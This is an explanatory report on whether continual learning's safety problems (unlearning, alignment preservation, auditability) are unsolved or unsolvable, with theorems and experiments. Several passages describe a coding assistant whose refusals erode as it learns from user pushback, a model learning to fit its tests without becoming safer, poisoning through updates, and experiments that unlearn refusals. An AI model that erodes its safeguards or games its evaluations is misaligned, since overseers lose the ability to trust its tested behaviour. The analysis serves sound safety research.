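# Are the safety problems of continual learning unsolved or unsolvable?

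## What continual learning is and what has been claimed about its safety

Continual learning is learning that continues after an AI system's release and makes lasting changes to the system. People learn this way. Someone who starts a new job, for example, picks up the habits of the office and still has them a month later. Most AI models in use today don't learn like this. Their developers finish training them, then test and release them, and the models stay the same however many people use them. Researchers have tried for decades to build systems that keep learning, and AI companies and investors have recently taken a strong interest in this work.

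People who work on AI safety have reason to be uneasy about continual learning, because they do much of their work before a model's release and count on the model not changing afterwards. A model that keeps learning may absorb something private or harmful that its operator cannot remove. It may also gradually stop behaving well. After an accident, an inspector may find that the version that caused it no longer exists. Better methods may solve some of these problems, but others might have no solution.

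### Training, weights and release

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation, and the numbers in it that training adjusts are its weights. A large model has billions of them, and they determine how it behaves. They start out random. A training program then feeds the network a passage of text, measures how badly the network predicted each next word, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. It moves all the weights a small step in the better direction and goes on to the next passage. One step looks like this:

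w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w is the full list of weights, L is the error (the "loss"), ∇L is the gradient, which gives the slope of the error for each weight, and η sets the size of the step. After a huge number of these steps, the network predicts text well and has learned a great deal of what the text was about. Each fact is stored across many weights, and each of those weights is also used for other facts and skills.

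Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training on a large body of text gives the model general knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely in post-training, which adjusts the same weights as pre-training.

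After that the developer freezes the model. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, a chatbot that seems to remember a user from last week is looking up notes in a separate database, and praise or complaints during a chat do not change the weights. Developers freeze the model because further training tends to overwrite what it has already learned, and because malicious users could teach racism to a model that updated on every piece of user feedback. Developers do replace their models, but with separate versions that each go through their own round of training and testing.

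### Three places to keep a lesson

Continual learning researchers used to assume that a model would store what it learned in its weights. In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how a system can now also accumulate abilities in the software around the model, as stored memories, reusable skills and rules of conduct. Where a developer chooses to store what the system learns matters a good deal for safety.

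Suppose a small accountancy firm uses an AI assistant, and one client, Mrs Hale, asks the firm never to email her bad news because her husband reads her email. The assistant should learn this. Two years later, Mrs Hale moves to another accountant and asks the firm to forget everything about her.

Text memory consists of lasting notes that a system stores as readable text outside its weights. For example, the assistant writes "Mrs Hale: bad news by phone only" in a file, and the surrounding software pastes that line into the model's input whenever her name comes up. To remove the memory, somebody has to delete the line and any copies the assistant made in summaries or handover notes, which a text search will usually find.

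The firm could instead use an attachable module. The best-known kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Where the model has a large table of weights W, the adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the system calculates with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32 adds two tables of 4,096 by 32, which together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6 per cent as many. Training changes only B and A, so when Mrs Hale leaves, the firm can detach the adapter and restore the original model exactly. This works well if she had her own adapter. If one adapter was trained on data from fifty clients, the firm must discard it for all fifty or train a new one on the other forty-nine.

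Suppose, finally, that the firm's supplier trains the model itself on each month's conversations, including Mrs Hale's. Training changes every weight slightly, and the changes due to her mix with those due to everyone else, so there is no separate entry for her that the supplier could delete. The supplier can return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before she became a client, but it then loses two years of other lessons or has to repeat them without her. Otherwise it must try to remove her influence from the current weights. The model may also have learned discretion from her and become more careful with other married clients, and it is not obvious whether that counts as remembering her.

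The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) draws the same contrast between deleting a document and operating on the weights, for which it says no reliable method is known. It uses "continual learning" only for changes to the weights, while Hou and colleagues use the term for lasting changes anywhere in the system. The wider sense is more useful here because the narrower one excludes the safest designs by definition. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a design is safer when its updates are bounded and legible, meaning that the system cannot drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested and that a person can read what it has learned. Both properties come in degrees. Text memory tends to have them and changes to the weights tend not to, though there could be exceptions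 either way.

*Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) argues for updating a model's weights. It says that a system that stores and retrieves text perfectly has still not learned anything, because nothing has forced it to compress what it stores into general patterns. It also says that some knowledge can't be put into words, such as the visual texture that separates a tumour from a harmless mark on a scan. But it concedes that the text-based approach works and may keep winning. A benchmark by Asawa and colleagues gives that concession some support. They ran sequences of tasks with and without a carried-over history, and according to the summary in *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, leaving the history in the model's input beat dedicated memory products. That result compares only ways of keeping text, so it doesn't show what good weight updates would add.

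### Forgetting, and how well current methods learn in sequence

The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on new data. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. It happens because the training step above uses a gradient computed only from the error on the new data. The step changes each weight to reduce that error, even if earlier abilities depend on the weight's old value. Hou and colleagues formally define the aim as keeping the total error low over all tasks so far, as a model meets tasks 1 to K in order with little or no access to data from earlier tasks.

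Engineers have several remedies. They can mix old examples in with the new ones (replay), restrict each step to directions that interfere little with earlier tasks, or give each task its own part of the network. They can also make important weights expensive to move. The standard example of that last approach, elastic weight consolidation, trains on

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w*_i)²

where w* is the old set of weights and F_i estimates how much the old tasks depend on weight i. The number λ shows the underlying difficulty plainly. Set it to zero and the model learns freely and forgets; set it very high and the model keeps everything and can barely learn. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity. A better method can ease the terms of the trade, but somebody still has to decide what should stay and what may move.

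Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting still is. Stephanie Chan, who studies how AI models learn, considers it less of an issue now. In her lecture slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), she points to the greater capacity of large models, to adapters and to replay. Hou and colleagues cite experiments by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more, though the models tested had only one to seven billion weights, which is small by present standards. They also cite Zheng and colleagues, who found that part of the apparent loss is recoverable because the model still has the knowledge but has lost the ability to apply it to the task. Researchers also disagree about forgetting in reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues report that it causes less forgetting than training on fixed examples, because the model learns from its own answers and so strays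 less from its previous behaviour. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) challenges that belief with newer and more varied tests on models that handle images and text, in which standard reinforcement learning also caused forgetting.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of continual learning methods. The team applied eight methods from four families to one model, Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion weights, over several sequences of tasks. After every stage they tested the model on all the stages to see how new learning affected earlier tasks. Two of the methods rewrite text: GEPA revises the model's standing instructions, and ACE keeps a playbook of notes. Two use supervised training: SFT trains the model on correct answers, and SDFT also keeps it close to its own earlier behaviour. Two use reinforcement learning: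 GRPO strengthens the better of several attempted answers, and SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse ones. The last two compress context: Cartridges distils documents into a small attachable memory, and In-place TTT changes some weights for a single input and then resets them.

In one test the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions on finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved on finance by almost 40 per cent, but lost nearly all of that gain once the biology stage began. This shows that written instructions can lose their old contents, just as weights can, if the optimiser rewrites them to suit the newest task. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above its starting level on all three subjects. The compression methods' scores stayed roughly flat.

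Another test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and facts that had not. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. The team coined the phrase "catastrophic memorizing" for the failure to revise outdated beliefs without disturbing the rest. But their appendix weakens this result considerably. Many of the Wikipedia "changes" were only reformatting, and the scoring gave no credit for nearly right answers. When the team removed the cosmetic edits and gave partial credit, most of the damage to unchanged facts disappeared. SFT and SDFT still barely picked up the new facts, and even SDPO and GRPO reached only about 0.22 on the last batch, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

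The ranking of the methods changed again when the task was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise. The signal in these reports is faint and noisy. GRPO, the strongest method on changed facts, got worse, while SDFT and Cartridges held up best. Each year's test had only 50 reports, so chance alone can move a yearly score by about seven percentage points. In a final test, on chains of actions in an email program, learning clearly helped. Notes in a playbook raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent, and training on a stronger model's successful runs raised Qwen3-8B's success from zero to 40 per cent. On ten-step chains, nearly everything failed.

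No method did well throughout, and the best choice depended on how the world was changing. The conditions were also mild. Most of the tests had three to six stages of about sixteen training steps each, while a deployed system might face thousands of updates. On the other hand, the tests used one small model without its reasoning mode, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models. The tests also measured only competence, so a method could pass all of them and still leave a model more willing to help with a crime.

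### What a frozen model gives safety work

When a model is frozen, evaluators test the same weights that people use. If an AI safety institute finds in March that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, the finding still holds in September, provided that the developer has not issued a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains how such a finding can become outdated when a model learns from its users. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to write attack software. Some users push back and explain that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it learns that pushback usually comes from honest people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. Earlier test results then no longer describe the assistant, even though nobody attacked it.

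Safety work also has what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls a last-mover advantage. Developers do their alignment training and testing at the end, so no later training undoes it. Under continual learning, the system keeps learning from whatever it meets in use, which could undo that work. Developers could repeat the safety work after each update, but Chan objects that present methods are too expensive to run continually, and that a model which learns from everything can also learn to fit its tests without becoming any safer.

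Freezing a model's weights solves only part of the problem, because an assistant with months of notes may behave differently from the same model with an empty memory. Evaluators cannot easily simulate a realistic history before release, but they can read the notes an assistant accumulates.

Three problems follow, and they are different enough that each may have its own answer.

Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data, or a chosen piece of knowledge, from a trained model. The data to remove are the forget set, and the data to keep are the retain set. Under the strictest common standard, retrain equivalence, the model should be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the forget set. Under a more lenient standard, the model only has to stop giving out the unwanted knowledge. Mrs Hale might want the strict version, while a regulator worried about recipes for nerve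 gas might care more about whether the knowledge can come back.

Alignment preservation means keeping a model's intended values and refusals intact while it learns other things. It overlaps with catastrophic forgetting, because refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and experiments have shown that even harmless-looking further training can weaken them. But preventing forgetting would not be enough, because a model can remember how to refuse and still learn not to. The coding assistant, for example, correctly learned that its users preferred it not to refuse.

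A system is auditable if an examiner can establish which version of it acted, how that version came about and whether it meets a standard. Identifying the version is easy with a frozen model, because its name refers to a single set of weights. If a model changes every hour, an investigator needs to know which hour's version acted, what it had learned by then and from whom.

Progress on one of these problems can make another harder. Methods that protect old knowledge from new training help preserve refusals, but they may also protect something the operator later needs to remove. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) question the field's usual assumption that a lifelong learner should retain everything. The need for unlearning is a practical reason to doubt that assumption.

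### The claim of April 2026

Aubakirova and Bornstein published their article on 22 April 2026 on the website of the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Most of it argues for letting models learn by updating their weights. Near the end, they divide the problems that arise when developers try this into two groups.

One group consists of engineering problems: catastrophic forgetting, the mixing of permanent rules with temporary facts in the same weights, the failure of a corrected fact to update what follows from it, and unlearning. According to the paper, "unlearning remains impossible" because "there is no differentiable operation for subtraction", meaning that training can add an influence to a network but has no matching step that removes one.

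The paper then lists four safety problems. Alignment can degrade unpredictably. Continuous updates give attackers a way to poison the model with bad data. Auditability breaks down because a model that keeps changing has no fixed version to test and certify. Privacy risks grow as users' conversations go into the weights. The paper calls these "open problems, not fundamental impossibilities", and says that solving them belongs on the research agenda as much as solving "core architectural challenges".

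Read strictly, the optimistic sentence does not cover unlearning. "These" refers to the four problems just listed, which the paper separates from the architectural ones. Unlearning appears a paragraph earlier, with the opposite verdict. On a more charitable reading, "remains impossible" means only that nobody can do it yet, since the paper introduces the whole passage as a list of failures that are "so far, unsolved at scale". But the reason given is that an operation is missing, which is a claim about what networks allow and does not fit that reading well. If the claim is correct, more effort with the same tools will not help.

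The two groups overlap in practice. Fully fixing the problem of private conversations in the weights means removing them, and the same is true of poisoned data that nobody caught in time. If unlearning were impossible, a developer could still filter the training data, keep personal data in text or modules, or go back to an old checkpoint, but it could not repair the current weights. Two of the four "open problems" could then be solved only by prevention or by starting again.

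The authors assert the sentence without argument and cite no theorem, experiment or method to support it. The advances they then call for, such as sparser architectures and better self-improvement loops, are meant to make models learn more. They consulted researchers and founders in the field, so their optimism may reflect informed opinion. It also suits their employer, which invests in AI companies. The article surveys continual-learning start-ups and names the start-up world as one of its audiences. A month earlier, in *Investing in Deeptune*, Mascorro and Casado (2026) had announced an a16z investment in the related business of building reinforcement-learning environments. This commercial interest does not make the claim false, but it is a reason to look for support elsewhere.

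## What "impossible" would mean and what evidence could show it

People who call a technical task impossible, as Aubakirova and Bornstein call unlearning, may mean that no method can exist, that no method can be fast enough, that no company could use one and stay competitive, or just that nobody knows a method yet. These claims need different evidence, and developers and regulators should respond to them differently.

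### Four claims that share a word

Only a theorem can show that no method can exist. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) offers one for continual learning, called the "impossibility triangle". According to the theorem, a system that carries knowledge from task to task only in its weights cannot combine zero forgetting (accuracy on every old task stays exactly the same), online learning (the new weights depend only on the previous weights and the current task's data) and a fixed number of weights. A network that never changed would satisfy all three conditions, so the proof must also assume that the system learns something.

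The paper lists how existing methods work around the theorem. Elastic weight consolidation allows a little forgetting, replay reuses old data, and progressive networks add weights for every task. Hypernetworks, which generate a separate set of weights for each task, supposedly achieve all three properties. But a footnote says that the generator first goes through joint training, which looks like giving up online learning at an earlier stage. An engineer can learn from such a theorem which property to give up, and giving up a small part of one may be enough.

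A method can also exist but take too long to be useful. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) treat each task as defining a set of weight settings that perform well enough on it. A learner that never forgets must keep its weights in the overlap of all the sets so far. Finding a point in that overlap is at least as hard as deciding whether the sets overlap at all, and they argue that this makes the learner's problem NP-hard when the family of possible sets is rich enough. No known algorithm for an NP-hard problem stays fast on every case as the cases grow, and most computer scientists think none exists.

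Knoblauch and colleagues' simplest example of NP-hardness is doubtful because it uses a linear model, whose regions are defined by linear inequalities. Linear programming can quickly find a point that satisfies them all or show that none exists. Neural networks produce far more complicated regions, so NP-hardness is still plausible for them, but it would concern only the worst case. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate algorithms with guarantees, although in 2020 nobody had tried to derive one for continual learning.

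Cost is a separate matter. If Mrs Hale's data went into the weights, the supplier could retrain the model from scratch without them, which would by definition meet the strictest standard of unlearning. But a supplier that retrained a large model for every departing client might lose its business to one that didn't, and no theorem can settle whether it would. Knoblauch and colleagues note that retraining can require too much computation, and that the old data may be too sensitive or too expensive to keep. Chan similarly objects that present alignment methods cost too much to run continually. Claims like these depend on prices and rules, so cheaper computing or a law that imposed the same cost on every competitor could overturn them.

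Sometimes researchers don't know the answer. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, cites proofs that idealised agents keep their goals under certain conditions, and experiments in which alignment shifted over a limited number of updates. It leaves open how well alignment requirements hold up over longer runs in which the system also revises its own improvement procedure.

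According to the a16z sentence about "open problems", solutions are possible, and the wording implies that nobody has found them yet. The sentence doesn't address speed or cost, either of which could keep a problem unsolved for a very long time.

### The halting problem

An impossibility theorem depends on its assumptions and on its quantifiers, words such as "every" and "some". In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected dozens of results and found that some were too specific, or rested on unstated assumptions that limited their use. Their table marks several as unproved and one as proved only "under degenerate conditions".

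The halting problem is the classic example. The problem is whether a single program, H, could read the code of any program and always determine correctly whether that program halts or runs forever.

Suppose H exists. A programmer can then write a program D that obtains a copy of its own code and runs H on it. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

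The programmer needed H to build D. Every would-be decider therefore fails on some program, but no single program makes every decider fail. Any one program either halts or doesn't, so either a decider that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "runs forever" classifies it correctly. We may not know which of them is right, but the theorem doesn't rule out finding out.

People can often find out whether a particular program will stop. For example, suppose a loop runs while two whole numbers, x and y, are both above zero. On each pass, the user either moves 1 from x to y or takes 1 away from y. The loop must end, even though y can go up as well as down, because either choice lowers 2x + y by 1, and a positive whole number can't keep falling forever. If x and y both start at 5, the total starts at 15, so the loop makes at most 15 passes. Some tools search for such totals automatically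 and can handle industrial code such as device drivers, as long as they are allowed to answer "unknown" when they fail.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled whether each program in a whole class ever halts. The programs were Turing machines, which are minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. There are nearly 17 trillion such machines with five internal states and two symbols, or 181,385,789 after leaving out redundant ones. The team wrote partial deciders, each suited to some family of machines, and proved the last 13 cases individually. Of the machines that halt, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state problem, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

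Larger machines do reach this limit, though. Nobody knows whether certain six-state machines halt. One machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but no proof from those axioms can show that it does.

### Choosing which programs and updates to allow

Engineers who need certainty can reject programs they cannot check. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, lets users load small programs into it, and one that never finished could lock up the machine. *A different approach to BPF loops* (Corbet, 2021) describes how the kernel's verifier prevents this. At first it banned all loops. Since 2019 it has accepted loops if it can show, by simulating them, that they end within a set number of instructions. It still rejects some correct and safe programs because there are too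 many possibilities to check. A developer then proposed that programmers state the maximum number of repetitions in advance and let the kernel run the loop. This cut the checking time for one program from nearly 30 seconds to 0.15 seconds.

The same approach can work for AI. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) prove that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether all its outputs would pass a given test of alignment. They stress that this result is about arbitrary models. A developer can still build any number of models that have the desired property by starting with parts that provably have it and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

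Even when the theorem doesn't apply, checking a model may take too long. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation on an input of fixed length, so a checker could in principle try every input. But 125 characters of text, stored at eight bits each, can take 2^1000 values, or about 10^301, and no computer could try them all. Melo and colleagues suggest testing each output as it appears and replacing any that fails with a safe one. This works for any model that is sure to finish its calculation. However, somebody still has to write a test that captures what people want, and that may be the hardest part of the original problem.

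In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that every fully automatic update gate (a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed changes) misjudges some possible update, though limited guarantees are still possible when the tests and the number of proposals are finite. The designer of a continual learning system has to choose which updates to allow, and a theorem about every possible update does not necessarily apply if the designer allows only some of them. Mrs Hale's accountants could let the assistant learn about her only through notes, or through an adapter trained on her data alone. They could then remove what it had learned without having to solve unlearning for arbitrary changes to the weights.

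The restriction must actually rule out arbitrary programs, which it doesn't if the assistant may write code in its notes and then run it. Restrictions also rule out some useful behavior, just as the Linux verifier rejects some good programs. The assistant could no longer apply the discretion it learned from Mrs Hale to its other clients. If customers left for a less careful product as a result, the designer would have avoided the theorem but run into the economic problem.

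### What the evidence can establish

Encouraging theorems also depend on assumptions. In *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025) derive explicit limits on how much a network forgets, based on its width and the number of tasks, examples and training steps. Their network has one hidden layer and learns to classify artificial clusters of points, with the cluster centres for different tasks at right angles to each other. The result doesn't directly apply to language models, whose tasks overlap in ways that nobody has mapped.

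One working system refutes a claim of impossibility for the conditions in which it worked. If a supplier removed one client's influence from a model with eight billion weights, and the result met the agreed standard, that would show such removal is possible for that model and that kind of data, though removing the influence of a thousand clients one after another might still be impossible.

Failed attempts never prove that a method cannot exist, as Brady's prediction illustrates. They should still lower our confidence that one exists, especially if many people have tried very different approaches. Twenty failed adjustments to the same training method are weaker evidence than twenty failed attempts based on independent ideas.

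Results from small models, good or bad, may not hold for large ones. Aubakirova and Bornstein say that elastic weight consolidation and blending old weights with new ones tend to be "brittle at scale". But larger models might do better because of the extra capacity that Chan points to. Researchers can test this by repeating an experiment at several model sizes, though even a steady trend might not continue at the next size up.

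### A strong and a weak standard for each problem

Whether a problem counts as solved also depends on how strict our standard is. We wrote the standards in this table for this report, and they are not established benchmarks.

| Problem | Strong standard | Weak standard |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Retrain equivalence for any model, at low cost | The model relearns the removed data no faster than a model that never saw them |
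| Alignment preservation | No violation, ever | A violation rate below a stated limit, over N updates on specified data |
| Auditability | One certification that holds for good | The developer identifies every version it serves and tests each one within a stated delay |

A model that met the strong standard for unlearning would also meet the weak one, because a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data would learn the data at the same speed. But a model could meet the weak standard without meeting the strong one, so a proof that the strong standard is impossible to meet wouldn't rule out meeting the weak one. To test for the weak standard, a tester could take a model that had unlearned Mrs Hale's data and one that had never seen it, and train both on the same few emails from her. If the first learned to phone her with bad news after 10 training steps and the second needed 200,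 some of her data's influence had probably survived. A checkpoint from before she became a client could serve as the second model, but it would also lack two years of other lessons, which might affect how fast it learned.

Frozen models don't meet the strong standard for alignment either, since users keep finding ways round their refusals. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that impossibility results from logic rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. Testing can't provide such a guarantee, because no number of attempts can establish a violation rate of zero. If testers make n independent attempts to provoke a violation and see none, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 attempts, that limit is about one violation in a thousand.

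The weak standard specifies the number of updates because small risks add up. Suppose each update has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the model's refusals, independently of the others. About 99 per cent of experiments with ten updates would show no failure, but the model would have only a 37 per cent chance of keeping its refusals through a thousand updates. The standard also has to specify the data. The coding assistant in the Oxford Martin example lost its refusals by learning from mostly honest users, so a test that used only malicious data could have missed the problem.

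A frozen model comes close to meeting the strong standard for auditability. If the model keeps learning, a single certification would have to cover versions that do not exist yet. An examiner might try to certify the update procedure instead, but would need grounds for trusting every version it could produce. Under the weak standard, the length of the delay matters a great deal. If a supplier releases a new version every hour and takes a day to test each one, about 24 released versions are awaiting results at any moment. The supplier could hold each version back until it passes, but the assistant would then always lack the last day's learning.

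## Theorems about removing what a model has learned

Some models have an operation for subtracting what they have learned. Aubakirova and Bornstein call unlearning impossible because, they say, training has no such operation, and they conclude that false or toxic knowledge "has no surgical remedy". The operation is simple enough to carry out by hand, and doing so makes it easier to see what goes wrong in a deep network.

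### Models that allow exact subtraction

Suppose an accounting firm stores only the number of its clients, five, and their average fee, £300. One client, Mrs Hale, paid £500 and wants all trace of it removed. The five fees add up to £1,500, so the other four add up to £1,000 and average £250. The firm replaces its stored numbers with four and £250, which are exactly what it would have stored if she had never been a client, and it doesn't have to look up anyone else's fee. In general, removing a number x from n numbers with mean m leaves a mean of (nm − x)/(n − 1).

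Cao and Yang, who introduced machine unlearning in 2015, used the same idea. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), they placed a layer of sums between the training data and the learning algorithm, so that forgetting an example required updating only a few sums.

Linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to data, also allows exact removal. Suppose the firm predicts how many hours an account will take from the number of invoices. Its four clients sent in 1, 1, 2 and 2 hundred invoices, and their accounts took 5, 2, 3 and 5 hours. The best rule of the form "hours = θ × hundreds of invoices" has θ = 23/10 = 2.3, where 23 is the sum of the products and 10 is the sum of the squared invoice numbers. Mrs Hale is the client with one hundred invoices and five hours. To remove her, the firm calculates

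θ_new = θ + Σ x e / (1 − v)

Here x is her input (1), e is the rule's prediction for her minus the true answer (2.3 − 5 = −2.7), Σ is one divided by the sum of squares (0.1), and v is xΣx (also 0.1). The correction is 0.1 × (−2.7) / 0.9 = −0.3, so θ becomes 2.0. Refitting the rule to the other three clients also gives 18/9 = 2.0.

With many inputs, Σ becomes a table of numbers, but the formula has the same form. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) derives it from the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for updating such tables. *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (2023) proves that a similar update removes a block of examples exactly. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses the same kind of calculation to build a fast approximate update for small groups of examples.

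So the subtraction argument is false as a claim about learning in general. Exact removal works in these cases because the finished model depends on the data only through a few sums, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

### What training in sequence changes

A model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number the model is trained on. (This is an ordinary gradient step with η = ½ on the loss ½(w − x)².) If the model is trained on 8 and then 4, the weight moves to 4 and stays there. In the opposite order, it moves to 2 and then to 5.

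Suppose the operator wants to remove the 8 from the model that was trained on it first. Its records show that the 8 moved the weight up by 4, so it subtracts 4 and gets 0. But a model trained only on the 4 would have ended at 2. The subtraction fails because the 8 also changed the effect of the next step. Without the 8, the 4 would have moved the weight up by 2, but the 8 had already moved the weight to 4, so the 4 left it unchanged.

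We can still repair a model this simple. Each later step halves what remains of an earlier one, so the 8 now contributes only 2 to the weight, and subtracting 2 gives the right answer. In a deep network, how much later steps shrink or magnify an earlier contribution depends on the weights at every step in between, and those weights would have been different without the example. Nobody knows a general way to calculate the right correction exactly with much less computation than repeating the training.

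*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence on earlier updates among the reasons unlearning is hard. Another is that training is partly random. Programs shuffle the data and run on parallel processors whose timing varies, so training twice on the same data can produce different models. The paper also explains that Cao and Yang's sums don't help much here, because their method needs a learning algorithm whose queries to the data are fixed in advance, whereas each step in training a deep network depends on the results of all the earlier steps. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), an explainer on cleverhans, the same research group's blog, points out that erasing an example's contribution would first require calculating it.

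Aubakirova and Bornstein are therefore right that no known method can use little compute to find a training example's contribution in a deep network's finished weights and remove it. But retraining without the example, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, still removes that contribution.

### The retrain equivalence theorem

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove a more precise claim. They measure the distance between an unlearned model u and a model r retrained from scratch on the retain set as

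d(u, r) = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(u, x_i) − Pred(r, x_i)‖²

where x_1 to x_m are test inputs and Pred is a model's prediction. Unlearning achieves retrain equivalence if this distance is at most a chosen tolerance, ε. Bourtoule and colleagues use a stricter definition. Because training is random, they require that the unlearning procedure produce each possible model exactly as often as retraining would.

The theorem is about local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Developers like local methods because the compute they need doesn't grow with the rest of the training data. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the usual training step, w ← w + η ∇L(w), so that the model gets worse at the examples it should forget. It comes closer than any other common method to subtracting what the model learned from those examples.

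Yu and colleagues consider two linear models that train on the same two datasets in opposite orders. At each stage, the model fits the new data while staying close to its previous weights. Both models then go through identical gradient ascent on the same forget set. They prove that the two models' predictions drift apart exponentially with the number of ascent steps, so after enough steps the models can't both be within ε of the same retrained model.

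The proof begins by showing that the two orders almost never lead to the same weights. For random data drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exact match is zero. Let Δ be the gap between the two sets of weights. If the forget set has k examples with inputs X and answers y, one step of gradient ascent on the squared error is

θ ← θ + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

Apply this to both models and subtract one result from the other. The answers y are the same for both, so they cancel, leaving

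Δ ← (I + M)Δ, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δ unchanged, so M alone determines how the gap changes. The gap stays the same in directions that play no part in the forget examples. In the other directions, each step multiplies it by a number above 1. For example, a gap that starts at 0.01 and grows by 10 per cent a step would be 0.026 after ten steps and 1.17 after 50.

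Yu and colleagues prove that this gap affects what the models predict, and that a random test set with at least k inputs will detect it. If two unlearned models' predictions are 1.17 apart, at least one of them must differ from the retrained model's prediction by at least half that distance, because no single prediction can be closer than that to both.

Removal can be exact for linear regression under some conditions and impossible under others. The exact formula is not local, because it uses Σ, which contains information about every client and not only Mrs Hale. It also starts from the single best fit to all the data. A model that trains in stages and has more weights than examples can end up with many different sets of weights, depending on the order of the stages.

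The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. Suppose the forget set has one example, for which the correct weight is 1, and the two models start at 2.00 and 2.01. If each model's distance from 1 again grows by 10 per cent a step, they reach 118.39 and 119.56 after 50 steps. Both are useless by then, which matters more than the gap between them. Gradient ascent on a squared error never converges, so in practice people stop early, and the theorem doesn't rule out both models being acceptable after three steps. The proof also covers only gradient ascent on linear models, and Yu and colleagues rely on experiments for everything else.

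The same problem arises, only later, if each model is compared with its own retrained version, trained in the same order without the forget set. The distance between the two retrained versions is fixed, so a gap that keeps growing will eventually exceed it.

### The same effect in language models

Yu and colleagues tested whether order matters within the first few steps. They took five language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and trained each one further in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusing harmful requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusal stage first, second, third or last, and then tried to make each version unlearn its refusals.

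The experiments used three local methods: gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and SimNPO. NPO makes smaller updates as the unwanted answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model, and SimNPO drops the comparison with the original. The experiments produced 60 unlearned models.

The versions diverged within a few steps. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if refusals had come first in training and by 2.9 if they had come last. Gradient ascent also affected accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the change differed between orders by 24 percentage points for the 13-billion Llama model and by 28 for the 14-billion Qwen model. Two Llama models that made nearly identical predictions before unlearning still diverged, so testing a model's behaviour beforehand may not show how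 it will respond to unlearning.

Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals were the last thing the model had learned. The paper reports one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but its table of results shows two. When the largest Qwen model had learned the refusals last, gradient ascent even made them slightly more likely.

In a smaller experiment, a model learned two wordings of a harmful answer and one refusal, in each of the six possible orders. The team then made it unlearn one of the harmful wordings. Both harmful wordings disappeared in the two orders that began with the one to be unlearned, and the other wording survived in the remaining four.

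These results show that a local method cannot guarantee the same outcome for every training history. They don't show how far any model was from a retrained one, because the team made no retrained models for comparison. The team repeated runs only for the smallest models, so most of the results come from a single run. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), a short note on deleting concepts from language models, also supports the general point. The order of the deletions changed the result, and changed it more when the concepts overlapped.

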